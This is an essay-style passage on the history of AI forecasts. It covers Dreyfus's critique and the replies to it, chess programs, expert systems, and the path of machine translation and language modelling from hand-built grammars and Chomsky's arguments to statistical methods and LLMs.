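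Dreyfus attributed this to three things that people do and programs did not. One was fringe consciousness, a background awareness of things outside a person's focus. Newell and Simon had recorded a chess player thinking aloud, and early on he remarked that one of his opponent's pieces was undefended. Dreyfus argued that the player could not have found it by checking the pieces and their defenders one after another, because people consider fewer than 100 positions before a move and this player still had to work out the consequences. He concluded that something about the whole board had drawn the player's attention to the right place. The player started "counting out", or going through moves and replies one by one as programs did, only after that.

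People can also tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program planned its solutions to logic problems using a division of the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. The programmers had made that division themselves before the program ran, so in Dreyfus's view they had already done the part that required insight.

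The other human ability he described was ambiguity tolerance, which lets people use words that are only as exact as the occasion requires. "Stand near me" can mean pressing close when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, but between scientists at Los Alamos it might mean a mile away. The listener works out the meaning from the purpose, without needing an exact distance.

Dreyfus acknowledged that a computer might still get the same results in some other way. He therefore argued that it could not get the information it needed, because a computer needs every item in an explicit and unambiguous form. Someone who bets on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, jockey and past performance. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may just have had a fight with the owner, and the list of facts that could matter has no end. A program could never check them all, and if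 it left some out, it would sometimes miss the one that decided the race. To choose the essential facts for itself, it would need another program to tell it how to choose, and so on until a person stepped in. Dreyfus saw a similar problem in language. Each word in a passage helps to fix the meaning of the others, so a program would need to know what the other words meant before it could interpret any one of them.

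He then sorted intelligent activities into four areas and gave a verdict on each.

| Area | Examples | Prospects on a digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Memorising nonsense syllables, translating word by word from a dictionary | Good |
| Simple formal | Nim, checkers, routine proofs in logic, reading a typed page | Good |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, complicated puzzles | Slight |
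| Non-formal | Riddles, ordinary language, recognising varied or distorted patterns | None |

Dreyfus thought that researchers had succeeded at associationistic and simple formal tasks and had wrongly assumed that chess and language were harder tasks of the same kind. He advised them to divide the work between people and machines. He wrote that a chess player who picked out the interesting part of the board and let a machine count out the moves would be "a formidable opponent".

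### Two readings of "digital computer"

Dreyfus argued that significant progress on chess, language and similar tasks "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype was the human brain. Armstrong and colleagues take this at face value as a limit on digital machines, so they count digital programs that beat all humans at chess, translate most passages understandably and win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as evidence against him. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus used "digital computer" to mean a digital computer with a symbolic program, and that Shannon and others used such terms in the same narrow way. On this reading, Muehlhauser finds the critique largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

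Much of the text supports the wider reading. Dreyfus wrote that a digital computer cannot cope with intrinsic ambiguity "by its very nature as a discrete machine", and that machines able to handle the non-formal area "could not be digital computers". He repeated the claim in a later article, which Papert (1968) quotes in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. There he allowed that some kind of computer could be intelligent, since the brain is one, but denied that a digital computer could.

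Other passages fit Muehlhauser's reading better. Dreyfus conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, including the brain. He thought this was of little practical help, because nobody knew the brain's equations and solving them would take far too long. He also saw no way to set a limit on how closely clever heuristics might approximate human results, and he thought only experiments could show how far faster machines and better programs would get. The programs he examined mostly used explicit rules, lists or searches. Several learned to some extent, including a checkers player and programs that recognised printed letters, but his bibliography does not include Rosenblatt's papers on the perceptron.

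Dreyfus's conclusion seems to have covered every digital computer, but his reasons applied only to programs that handle explicit facts under explicit rules. Although a neural network on a digital chip is also a discrete machine, since its weights have a fixed number of digits, nobody lists the facts it may use or decides beforehand which are essential. The endless lists and regresses that Dreyfus described therefore do not obviously arise. He extended evidence about one class of programs to a larger class, as Minsky and Papert did when they judged many-layered networks by the perceptron. Taken literally, his forecast about digital computers has failed, but the narrower forecast that his reasons support, that explicit rules would not master ordinary language, has done much better.

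### Papert's and McCarthy's replies

Papert replied to Dreyfus in a very hostile MIT memo, a year before *Perceptrons* came out. He divided the critique into three claims: that a limit exists somewhere, that the field had stagnated, and that the limit was near. He thought that only the third could matter to anyone's research, and that Dreyfus had no way to tell where the limit was.

Papert's main charge was that Dreyfus kept treating his own failure to think of a method as evidence that no method existed. The circle of word meanings was an example. Take the equations

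$$x + y = 101, \qquad x - y = 99.$$

Dreyfus's reasoning implies that nobody could solve the equations, because $x$ depends on $y$ and $y$ depends on $x$. But adding them gives $2x = 200$, so $x$ is 100 and $y$ is 1. Dreyfus had also said that a machine could not see a line drawing of a transparent cube as facing first one way and then the other. Papert replied that a program by Adolfo Guzman, which combined ambiguous local clues to divide a drawing into solid objects, could easily do this.

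Papert also had a good answer to Dreyfus's horse race example. Dreyfus had compared the computer with a human who never overlooks anything, but people at the races also miss decisive facts, so a machine that sometimes misses them may be no worse than a person. Dreyfus had also ignored the size of computers. Papert asked whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better, and much larger machines eventually did.

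Some of the supposed limits came from the choice of equipment. In a later article, Dreyfus complained that MIT's robot took minutes to pick up a block. The researchers had chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easier to program, and they cut the time by a factor of ten while his article was in press.

The programs that Papert cited as successes worked on small, tidy problems, such as algebra exercises and drawings of blocks. He had no program that could handle ordinary conversation, which he said everyone knew was hard. He suspected that programs did badly because they lacked knowledge. He thought an intelligent system would need so much knowledge that it would have to be large, and he expected the main obstacles to be shortages of money and talented people.

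Dreyfus continued the argument for decades, later with his brother Stuart. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, agreed with the brothers that nobody had yet given computers common-sense knowledge, but he pointed out that this did not prove the problem unsolvable. Researchers had formulated the problem in the 1950s, but they did not formalize non-monotonic reasoning, which lets a program withdraw a conclusion when it learns something new, until the late 1970s. McCarthy also allowed that AI might need processes besides logic. His point that an unsolved problem may still be solvable applies to any undated forecast based on observed difficulty, though it gives no reason to expect success either.

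In the passages McCarthy quotes, the brothers had by then narrowed the claim to what computers "functioning as analytic engines" cannot copy and what is complicated "for a logic machine". As an alternative, they suggested that a child who plays with liquids and solids for years may learn no theory of physics and simply store typical cases, then respond to new ones by their similarity to the old. McCarthy complained that they had not described how this recognition of similarity worked. It also did not explain how people combine facts from separate sources, as Sherlock Holmes did when he identified a horse thief by connecting a dog's failure to bark with the dog's owner.

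In a 1988 essay in the journal *Daedalus*, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that neural networks deserved the chance they had lost to symbolic AI twenty years earlier. They still doubted that a network would reach human intelligence. A network can generalise from its examples in many ways, and they thought it might generalise as people do only if it had human needs and desires and a body like ours. This new prediction, about a different approach, now looks too pessimistic, at least about language, since networks have learned from text alone to generalise in ways that people mostly find natural.

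### Chess

Dreyfus's mistake about chess is harder to excuse. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, which beat him soundly. A newsletter then reprinted the game next to his remark that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that the remark had been a statement of fact, not a prediction. He was right about that sentence, but elsewhere in the 1965 paper he did predict that there would always be games "that people can win and machines cannot".

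MacHack became the first program to compete in human tournaments. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in a six-game match. This took forty years rather than the ten Simon had predicted, but Deep Blue was the kind of program Dreyfus had dismissed. It searched through moves and scored the resulting positions with a formula its engineers had built with help from grandmasters. A defender of Dreyfus can say that translation succeeded by learning from data after rules had failed, but cannot say the same of chess.

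Dreyfus had based his argument on exponential growth. Papert took 30 as a plausible number of legal moves in a chess position, so a program that looks $n$ half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) has about $30^n$ positions to examine. Looking two half-moves further takes a computer 900 times faster, so search depth increases slowly, but it keeps increasing as long as computers get faster. Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, enough to cover every line for about seven half-moves. A standard method called alpha-beta pruning skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move, and at best it doubles the depth. Dreyfus had said that all current heuristics either threw out good moves or left the risk of exponential growth. With alpha-beta pruning the growth remains exponential, but fast enough machines could still search to a useful depth.

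Dreyfus had drawn a sharp line between checkers, which machines could master, and chess, which they could not. In checkers, he wrote, a program could explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. The wording is a little ambiguous, but Papert showed that the claim is wrong if it is read as it seems to be meant. At about seven legal moves per position, looking twenty moves ahead gives $7^{20}$ lines, or roughly $8 \times 10^{16}$. A computer checking a million lines a second would need some 2,500 years, so the difference between the two games was one of degree.

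Dreyfus also had evidence that brute force worked. He observed in a footnote that programs without heuristics did at least as well as programs with them wherever anyone had compared the two. One without them, by Hao Wang, took under five minutes to prove all 52 of the logic theorems that Newell, Shaw and Simon had chosen for their own program, which proved 38. Dreyfus used such results to argue against imitating human thought. He was right that no such program thought like a grandmaster, but programs turned out not to need to think like one to play chess well.

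### How an expert system works

During the 1970s many researchers turned from general problem solvers to expert systems, which tested Papert's suspicion that knowledge was the main thing programs lacked. An expert system has a list of facts about the case at hand, a set of if-then rules, and a procedure that keeps applying rules until none applies. R1, Digital Equipment Corporation's program for configuring orders, worked this way. Its real rules were long, but three invented ones illustrate how they worked.

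- Controller rule: if a disk drive is unconnected and no controller has a free port, add a controller with two ports.
- Connection rule: if a disk drive is unconnected and a controller has a free port, connect the drive to it.
- Power rule: if the parts draw more power than the power supplies provide, add a power supply.

Suppose a customer orders three disk drives. Each drive draws 100 watts, each controller draws 50, and the cabinet comes with one 250-watt power supply. The program applies the first rule on the list whose conditions hold, then starts again from the top. The controller rule adds a controller, and the connection rule connects two of the drives to it, one at a time. The controller is now full, so the program adds another and connects the last drive. The parts draw 400 watts, so the power rule adds a second 250-watt supply. No rule applies after that, so the order is complete.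 Nobody had to specify the sequence of steps, and an engineer can read any rule and see what it is for.

Then the company releases a disk drive with a controller built in. If a customer orders three of these, the program adds two controllers that do nothing. An engineer can fix the controller rule by adding "and the drive has no controller of its own". But if a customer orders two old drives and a new one, the connection rule may plug the new drive into a port that an old drive needs, and the program again adds an unnecessary controller. The engineer has to change the connection rule as well.

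A program with three rules can be revised in a few minutes. But in 1987 Elliot Soloway and two colleagues reported that R1, by then known as XCON, had grown to about 6,200 rules, and that about half of them changed every year. The program still performed well and saved money, but it needed constant maintenance and was becoming harder to modify.

Writing the rules was also slow. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules, tried them on real cases and came back with more questions. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading promoter of expert systems, called acquiring knowledge the field's bottleneck. Dreyfus had given a reason to expect this difficulty when he remarked that chess masters could not tell programmers what short cuts they were supposedly using. If experts work partly by noticing things, some of what they know may never come out in an interview.

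Dreyfus had also allowed for a success like R1. He wrote that programs imitating the procedures of investment bankers merely showed that some human activities were simple and stereotyped enough to formalise. R1 is therefore weak evidence against him. But he could have said the same of almost any job after a program had learned to do it, which makes his view hard to test on expert systems.

Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they could fail badly on cases just outside those their designers had in mind. In 1984 McCarthy gave the example of MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended treatments for bacterial infections. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy noted that the drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would be dead by then. MYCIN had no rules about keeping a patient alive in the meantime.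 McCarthy concluded that some expert systems needed common sense, the problem he and the Dreyfus brothers argued about two years later.

### The 1984 panel

By then expert systems were a business. According to the textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and saved an estimated $10 million a year. That is about $100,000 per system in use, so R1's savings of $40 million were far from typical.

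At the main American AI conference in 1984, Drew McDermott chaired a panel on what might go wrong in the field. The panel included Roger Schank, who worked on programs that understand stories, and John McDermott, who created R1 and was not related to Drew. Drew McDermott said that researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years were deeply uneasy. They worried that expectations of AI were too high and that this would "eventually result in disaster". He called the disaster an "AI winter" and urged his colleagues to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

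This warning was about expectations. Investors leave when results fall short of what they were promised, so it would have made sense even if expert systems had kept improving. Strictly speaking, it wasn't a forecast of a stall, because it didn't identify an ability that machines would fail to achieve. Patrick Winston of MIT had voiced a similar fear in *Fortune* two years earlier. He said researchers had locked themselves into exaggerating more and more when money was short, and he worried that a new fad would again lead to disappointment.

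Other warnings concerned the technique. According to a 1984 article in *Fortune*, Minsky and Schank held that expert systems mostly used 20-year-old programming methods that had become practical only because computers had got cheaper, and that significant advances would have to wait for breakthroughs in programming. The article itself added that expert systems could not learn or pick out patterns in confusing data, and that they were likely to improve on human experts in very few jobs. These forecasts were about one approach rather than AI as a whole, and they have held up well. Programs later became good at learning and finding patterns through statistical methods and neural networks.

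The two kinds of warning are easy to confuse because both concerned the same boom. Muehlhauser finds that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about profitable programs for narrow jobs. The collection of forecasts he examined includes only three individual predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power. Investors were mostly betting on one technique. The market for the specialised computers that ran many expert systems collapsed in 1987. Many companies that sold the software failed over the next few years, though some of the programs stayed in use.

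## Hand-built grammars and the rival statistical methods

Expert systems covered narrow jobs, but linguists also tried to write rules for whole languages, mostly because governments wanted machines that could translate. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed the public a program that translated Russian into English. According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the program had 250 words and six grammar rules, and it raised hopes that good automatic translation would come soon. By 1960 one of the field's pioneers was predicting that it would never come. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that the main alternative to rules, counting how often words occur together, could not work either.

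### How a hand-built grammar parses a sentence

A hand-built grammar is a set of rules for a language that linguists write for a computer to apply. A very small one for English might look like this, with a vertical bar between alternatives:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{S} &\to \text{NP VP}\\
\text{NP} &\to \text{Pronoun} \mid \text{Article Noun} \mid \text{NP PP}\\
\text{VP} &\to \text{Verb NP} \mid \text{VP PP}\\
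\text{PP} &\to \text{Preposition NP}
\end{aligned}
$$

S stands for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase, VP for a verb phrase and PP for a prepositional phrase such as "in the drawer". To parse "She found the key", the program looks up each word in a dictionary and finds a pronoun, a verb, an article and a noun. It joins "the" and "key" into a noun phrase, adds "found" to make a verb phrase, and adds "she" to make a sentence. A translation program can then apply further rules to this structure, for example to move the verb to its place in a German sentence.

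"She found the key in the drawer" has two parses. Either the key in the drawer is the one she found, or the drawer is where she found it. "She found the key to the box in the drawer" has five. With $n$ such phrases after the object, the number of parses is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}\binom{2n+2}{n+1},$$

so three phrases give 14 parses and ten give 58,786. A human reader seldom notices more than one or two. The members of ALPAC (1966), the American advisory committee that saw no machine translation in immediate prospect, recalled that most linguists of the 1950s had thought ordinary sentences were usually unambiguous. The linguists learned otherwise when computers began to list every parse that a reasonable grammar allowed.

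A translator often has to pick the right parse. In *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), the Israeli logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example of "slow neutrons and protons". French puts the adjective after the noun, so a translator into French must choose between "des neutrons lents et des protons" and "des neutrons et des protons lents". The grammar allows both readings, but a physicist would know from the rest of the article whether the protons were slow too.

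The four rules above accept "She find the key" because they don't distinguish singular from plural. A linguist can prevent this by writing singular and plural versions of the rules, which roughly doubles the total. German noun phrases have three genders, four cases and two numbers, which makes 24 combinations. Linguists have a shorthand for such regular patterns, but it doesn't cover exceptions like "the police are" or "ten miles is a long way". If the linguist loosens a rule to accept "ten miles is", the program will also find new, incorrect parses for ordinary sentences. Covering more of the language therefore tends to make the ambiguity worse.

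### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

Bar-Hillel began work on machine translation at MIT in 1951. He later reckoned that a year after starting, he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on it. In *Machine Translation* (1953), he thought that accurate, fully automatic translation was out of reach in the near future because it would need a memory of trillions of bits, programs that became much more efficient by learning, or some combination of the two.

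Bar-Hillel made his best-known argument seven years later, in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). He imagined a very short story about a boy who loses his toy box and is happy to find it, and asked how a machine would translate the sentence that tells where it was, "The box was in the pen."

"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Most languages have different words for the two, so the translator has to choose. In Bar-Hillel's story, a toy box is in the pen. Any reader knows at once that this means a playpen, because a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen, even though the story doesn't mention size. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out the right meaning.

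Bar-Hillel was answering Warren Weaver, the mathematician whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research. Weaver suggested that a machine could settle a word's meaning by looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for an intelligent reader, who also uses knowledge from outside the text. A machine could take in the whole paragraph, or even the whole book, and still lack the fact it needed.

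Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why nobody could simply give the machine such facts. He thought this would require a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical" because the number of facts that people know is in a sense infinite. Somebody who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine and so on. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them all, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same. Bar-Hillel added that partial successes misled people. Those who had solved 80 per cent of a translation problem assumed that the rest would take a quarter as much effort again. He thought it would take many times as much, and that a few per cent would remain out of reach.

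The scope of the forecast is unclear. "No existing or imaginable program" covers every method, and in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, the survey to which the demonstration was an appendix, Bar-Hillel (1960) called the goal unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". In the appendix, he concluded only that the goal was out of the question "for the foreseeable future". Elsewhere in the survey, he wrote that machines whose programs did not let them learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would never translate consistently well, which leaves open the possibility that machines that do learn could. By 1962 he was calling speculation about using such machines for translation premature at best, and he expected that fully automatic translation would never match the quality of qualified human translators.

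Taken literally, Bar-Hillel's forecast covered the whole field, and its horizon moved between "the foreseeable future" and "never". His argument was narrower. It was a good argument against any program that gets its knowledge from people writing it down fact by fact, but he gave no reason why a machine could not learn the sizes of boxes and pens in some other way. Dreyfus overreached in the same way five years later. But Bar-Hillel defined his target much more clearly than most, as translation with no human help that was as good on average as the work of an average qualified translator.

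Others in the field took Bar-Hillel's critique seriously. Oettinger (1963), who worked on automatic dictionaries at Harvard, agreed with its main outlines. Bar-Hillel still wanted the work to continue, and he recommended that a machine produce a rough translation and a human "post-editor" correct it.

### ALPAC in 1966 and Pierce in 1969

John Pierce of Bell Labs, the sceptic of the 1961 panel, chaired ALPAC, which had several working translation systems to examine. The committee printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One system translated the Russian for "guinea pigs", literally "little sea pigs", as "the maritime piglets". Another listed alternative words, describing some flights as "safe/not dangerous/secure". The committee thought all four translations were harder to read than the samples from the 1954 demonstration, which used sentences chosen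 for the purpose.

The committee also cited a test in which readers of raw machine translations in physics were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations and had 29 per cent lower comprehension. It reported that the US Air Force was paying about $36 per thousand Russian words for machine translations corrected by people, while another government service charged $16 per thousand English words for better and faster human translations.

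In 1962 Bar-Hillel compared the time that machine translation saves with the extra time it takes to read. He supposed that a translator needs two hours for a page and that a hundred scientists read it in six minutes each, or ten hours in all. If the machine's version took them twelve minutes each, it would save two hours of translating but add ten hours of reading. In the reading test that ALPAC reported, machine translations took 21 per cent longer to read. At that rate the extra reading would come to only 2.1 hours, so the machine would about break even on time, though the scientists would also understand less of the page.

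ALPAC saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation and thought a sudden success "very unlikely", though it said nobody could rule one out. It also printed a letter from Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible but thought nobody could say when. The committee's modest forecast covered every method but only the near future, and it came true. For decades afterwards, no machine translated general scientific text well without human help.

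The report may have helped to bring that about. According to a textbook history quoted by Muehlhauser, the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. This is somewhat overstated, since Nelson (1967), writing in *Science* some months later, still listed projects at the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. The report also drew furious criticism for its narrow focus, according to Hirst (2013), and one member of the committee later claimed to have dissented. When funding falls after a forecast of slow progress, the slow progress that follows is weaker evidence that the forecaster understood the problem.

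ALPAC wanted the government to support computational linguistics as a science instead, whether or not it ever helped translation. A post on the blog Earning My Turns (2008) argues that the committee got the future "exactly wrong", because most linguists still made little use of computers while statistical translation was making remarkable progress. That criticism is fair about the committee's hopes for linguistics, but it seems harsh about the translation forecast, which concerned the immediate future. The progress came about forty years later.

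In 1969, Pierce turned to speech in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. General-purpose speech recognition "seems far away", he wrote in a summary that IEEE (2021) reproduces in slides, and special-purpose recognition was "severely limited". He had good grounds for this, since an IBM device that Science News had described two years earlier as promising recognised only the words "one" to "nine". Pierce argued that people recognise speech by having a general sense of what the conversation is about and guessing the rest, rather than by identifying each sound or word. He therefore thought a machine could not type whatever anyone said unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of language.

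"Far away" was right. The claim of impossibility has done worse, because machines learned to do part of the guessing with very little intelligence.

### What Chomsky proved and what he dismissed

The forecasts against statistics were just as confident. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky gave an opinion about probability and a proof about finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. These machines include n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it.

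English sentences can contain other sentences in the middle, as in "If S, then S", where the first S can itself be "If S, then S". Each "if" needs its own "then". A finite-state machine with $N$ states that reads $N+1$ "ifs" must be in the same state after two different numbers of them, say $i$ and $j$, because it has too few states to distinguish all the numbers. After that it treats the two cases alike, so if it accepts $i$ "ifs" followed by $i$ "thens", it also accepts $j$ "ifs" followed by $i$ "thens", which is not a sentence. So if the nesting can go on without limit, no finite-state machine can accept exactly the sentences of English.

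That proviso matters in practice. Kenneth Church helped bring statistics back into the field in 1988, but in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) he wants students to learn the other side of the argument as well. He accepts the proof and adds that it is hard to find real text with more than two or three levels of nesting. A model with a short memory also fails on more ordinary sentences. After "The keys to the cabinet in the hall", a model that uses only the previous two words, "the hall", predicts "is" instead of "are". Engineers knew this, but their attempts to repair the less common cases usually broke more sentences than they fixed.

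Chomsky's opinion about probability rested on two strings of words:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Presumably nobody had ever said either sentence. Chomsky concluded that any statistical model would rule them out on the same grounds, although every speaker of English can tell that the first is grammatical and the second is not. In 1969 he went further and called the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion "under any known interpretation of this term" (quoted in Ney 2013). He was interested in what speakers know about their language and was not forecasting how well machines would do. But most experts in AI and language processing, as Ney says, took the remark to be true, and it discouraged them from building statistical models.

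Chomsky was right about the simplest models. A model that counts pairs of words gives probability zero to a pair it has never met. The usual repair is smoothing, which mixes in the frequency of the single word:

$$P(w_k \mid w_{k-1}) = \lambda_2\, f(w_k \mid w_{k-1}) + \lambda_1\, f(w_k).$$

Here $f$ is a frequency counted in a body of text, and the two weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ add up to 1. If none of the pairs in Chomsky's strings occurred in that text, the first term is always zero. Both strings then get the same probability, because they contain the same five words and multiplication doesn't depend on order.

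Fernando Pereira tried a slightly better model in 2000, in a paper called *Formal grammar and information theory: together again?* His model also looks back only one word, but it passes through one of 16 hidden classes on the way:

$$P(w_k \mid w_{k-1}) = \sum_{c=1}^{16} P(c \mid w_{k-1})\,P(w_k \mid c).$$

The program learned the classes by adjusting its probabilities to fit a collection of newspaper text as well as possible, and words that occur in similar contexts ended up with similar classes. The model can therefore give a sensible probability to "green ideas" even if the pair never appeared in that text, because many words like "green" appeared there before many words like "ideas". It made Chomsky's grammatical string about 200,000 times as probable as the reversed one.

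This refutes the claim about all statistical models. It doesn't affect the proof, which applies to Pereira's model as much as to any other with a finite memory. Nor does it show that being grammatical is the same as being probable, since many grammatical sentences are very unlikely and some common strings are ungrammatical.

### Translation by counting

Frederick Jelinek, who had trained in information theory, took over IBM's speech recognition group in 1972. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that his team expected to need a grammar of English. A linguist in the group told them not to worry, because he would "just make a little grammar", and he never did. The team settled for trigrams, which predict each word from the two before it, and went on thinking for years that a grammatical method would be better. To recognise a sentence, the program searched for the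 string of words $W$ that best explained the sound $A$:

$$\hat W = \arg\max_W \; P(A \mid W)\,P(W).$$

The first factor is the probability of the sound if the speaker said those words. The second, the language model, is the probability that anyone would say them, and it handles some of the guesswork that Pierce thought only a native speaker could do. By 1984 the group had a system that took dictation in nearly real time with a 5,000-word vocabulary, if the speaker had trained it and paused after every word.

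In 1988 the group applied the formula to translation, with a French sentence in place of the sound. The language model stayed the same, and the other factor was now the probability of the French sentence as a translation of the English. IBM estimated this probability from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages.

A program can learn a dictionary from such text without any rules. Suppose it has two pairs of phrases, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". At first it treats every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word, so "maison" has a probability of 1/3 given "house". It then splits the credit for each French word among the English words in the paired phrase, in proportion to the current probabilities, and uses the credit to calculate new probabilities. After one round, "maison" has a probability of 1/2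 given "house". Given "the", "la" also has a probability of 1/2, but "maison" has only 1/4 because "the" appears in the second pair too. In the next round, "house" gets two-thirds of the credit for "maison", and the probability of "maison" given "house" rises to 4/7. With more rounds, this probability and that of "la" given "the" keep rising.

The IBM group submitted a paper on this to Coling, a leading conference on computational linguistics. An anonymous reviewer judged it beyond the conference's scope and said that by 1950 experts had universally recognised the statistical approach as mistaken, but the paper still appeared in the proceedings. Jelinek later made the review public, and the blog post *The crude force of computers is not science* (2010) reproduces it.

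Wilks (1994), in *Stone Soup and the French Room*, judged that IBM's statistical system had done better than many sceptics thought possible but still not as well as SYSTRAN, a much older system that relied on dictionaries and rules. Researchers adopted statistical methods anyway. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, say that very few papers at the field's main conference were statistical in 1990, but nearly all were ten years later. Google, which had used SYSTRAN for most languages, replaced it with its own statistical system in 2007.

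In 2011 Church, who had helped make the statistical approach succeed, forecast that translation research would return to linguistics and make more and more use of "richer and richer linguistic representations". He thought the statistical approach had nearly used up the easy cases. He was right that n-grams were reaching their limits, but the approach that replaced them used even less linguistics.

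### Neural translation and LLMs

In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio described a neural network that translated whole sentences with a mechanism called attention. For each word it produces, the network computes a weight for every word of the original and draws mostly on the words with the highest weights. It has no fixed window, so "keys" can influence "are" however many words come between them. Google switched to a neural system in 2016 and reported that it made about 60 per cent fewer errors than its statistical system on a sample of simple sentences. The transformer, which LLMs use, began a year later as a design for translation.

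In 2018 Microsoft claimed that its system matched professional translators on Chinese news. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated part of the comparison but showed raters whole documents instead of single sentences, and the raters clearly preferred the human translations. This result gave some support to Bar-Hillel's view that meaning depends on more than the sentence.

LLMs, which take in whole documents, have narrowed that gap. In the 2024 edition of the Conference on Machine Translation's yearly contest, where professional annotators mark the errors, a general-purpose LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was among the winners in nine of the eleven language pairs. The organisers still gave their report the subtitle "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet". By 2025 they were choosing difficult texts on purpose, because easy ones no longer separated the best systems. Literature was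 even harder. In a study published in 2025, Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen Eger found that LLM translations were more literal and less varied than published human ones. Professional judges who picked the best and worst of several versions nearly always recognised the human translation as better.

Bar-Hillel's 1962 forecast that machine translation of scientific and technical text would never approach human quality has failed. Whether machines have met his strict 1960 standard depends on the languages and the kind of text, and many agencies still employ post-editors, as he advised. His 1953 guess about what a good translator would need looks more accurate than his later predictions. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, learned 405 billion weights, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each.

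A current LLM will read Bar-Hillel's "pen" as a playpen, but its training text probably included his example many times. The "Winograd schemas", which Hector Levesque proposed as a test in 2011, are fairer evidence. In one of them, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the system must work out what "it" refers to. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that a neural network got about 90 per cent of the original set right after training on some 40,000 similar puzzles. They suspected that part of this success came from accidental clues in the wording. Even so, a system evidently can learn about the sizes of things from text, without anyone writing the encyclopedia.

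Bar-Hillel also warned against letting a machine pick the most frequent translation, because the result would read smoothly but be wrong in perhaps one sentence in twenty, with nothing to alert the reader. He preferred clumsy output that showed where the translation was uncertain. His warning still applies to neural systems, which write much more fluently than the systems he knew and make mistakes that are correspondingly harder to spot.

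### The dispute over what LLMs show about grammar

LLMs write grammatical English, which has reopened Chomsky's argument with the statisticians. This dispute is separate from whether LLMs understand what they write, since a program could master grammar without understanding anything. In a 2023 essay in *The New York Times*, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that LLMs can learn "impossible" languages as easily as possible ones. For example, a rule that places a marker a fixed number of words after the verb is impossible because the rules of human grammars depend on phrases, not word counts. If a system learns both kinds of language equally well, its success with English does little to explain why human languages are the way they are.

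Steven Piantadosi took the opposite view the same year in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. Chomsky had long held that children could not learn grammar from what they hear without a good deal of built-in knowledge of it. Piantadosi answered that LLMs have learned grammar from text without any such built-in knowledge. Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied that an LLM needs vastly more text than a child, and that a machine's ability to produce the right sentences does not explain how people do it.

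The point about quantity is strong against the largest models but weaker against smaller ones. A child may hear something like 100 million words before adolescence, whereas Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than 100,000 times as much. But in the 2023 BabyLM contest, researchers trained networks on 100 million words or fewer, and the best network picked the grammatical sentence from a pair about 85 per cent of the time, not far below the roughly 89 per cent for individual people.

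Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim about impossible languages directly in 2024. They rewrote English text according to unnatural rules and trained small networks on each version. Some rules shuffled the words randomly, and another always put a verb marker four words late. The networks learned all the impossible languages less well than English, though the difference was much smaller for the late marker than for the shuffles. In 2025, Imry Ziv, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir used the same method with more languages and more kinds of distortion. In most cases their networks learned the impossible version as easily as the real one, as Chomsky and his co-authors had predicted. Both groups used GPT-2, a 2019 design that is tiny by current standards, and a larger network might well behave differently.

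## Predictions that no machine would succeed

Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel examined hand-written programs and then drew conclusions about every digital computer. Other critics argued from the start that no machine could match the human mind, whatever method its builders used. Most of them gave no date. Even a machine that did everything a person can would not refute a few of these arguments, so it helps to ask what a machine would have to do to refute each one.

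### Taube on translation and evidence

Mortimer Taube trained as a philosopher, became a librarian and developed a forerunner of modern information retrieval. In *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines*, Taube (1961) argued that machines could never translate languages, learn as people learn, make decisions or carry out any other intelligent operation that people can.

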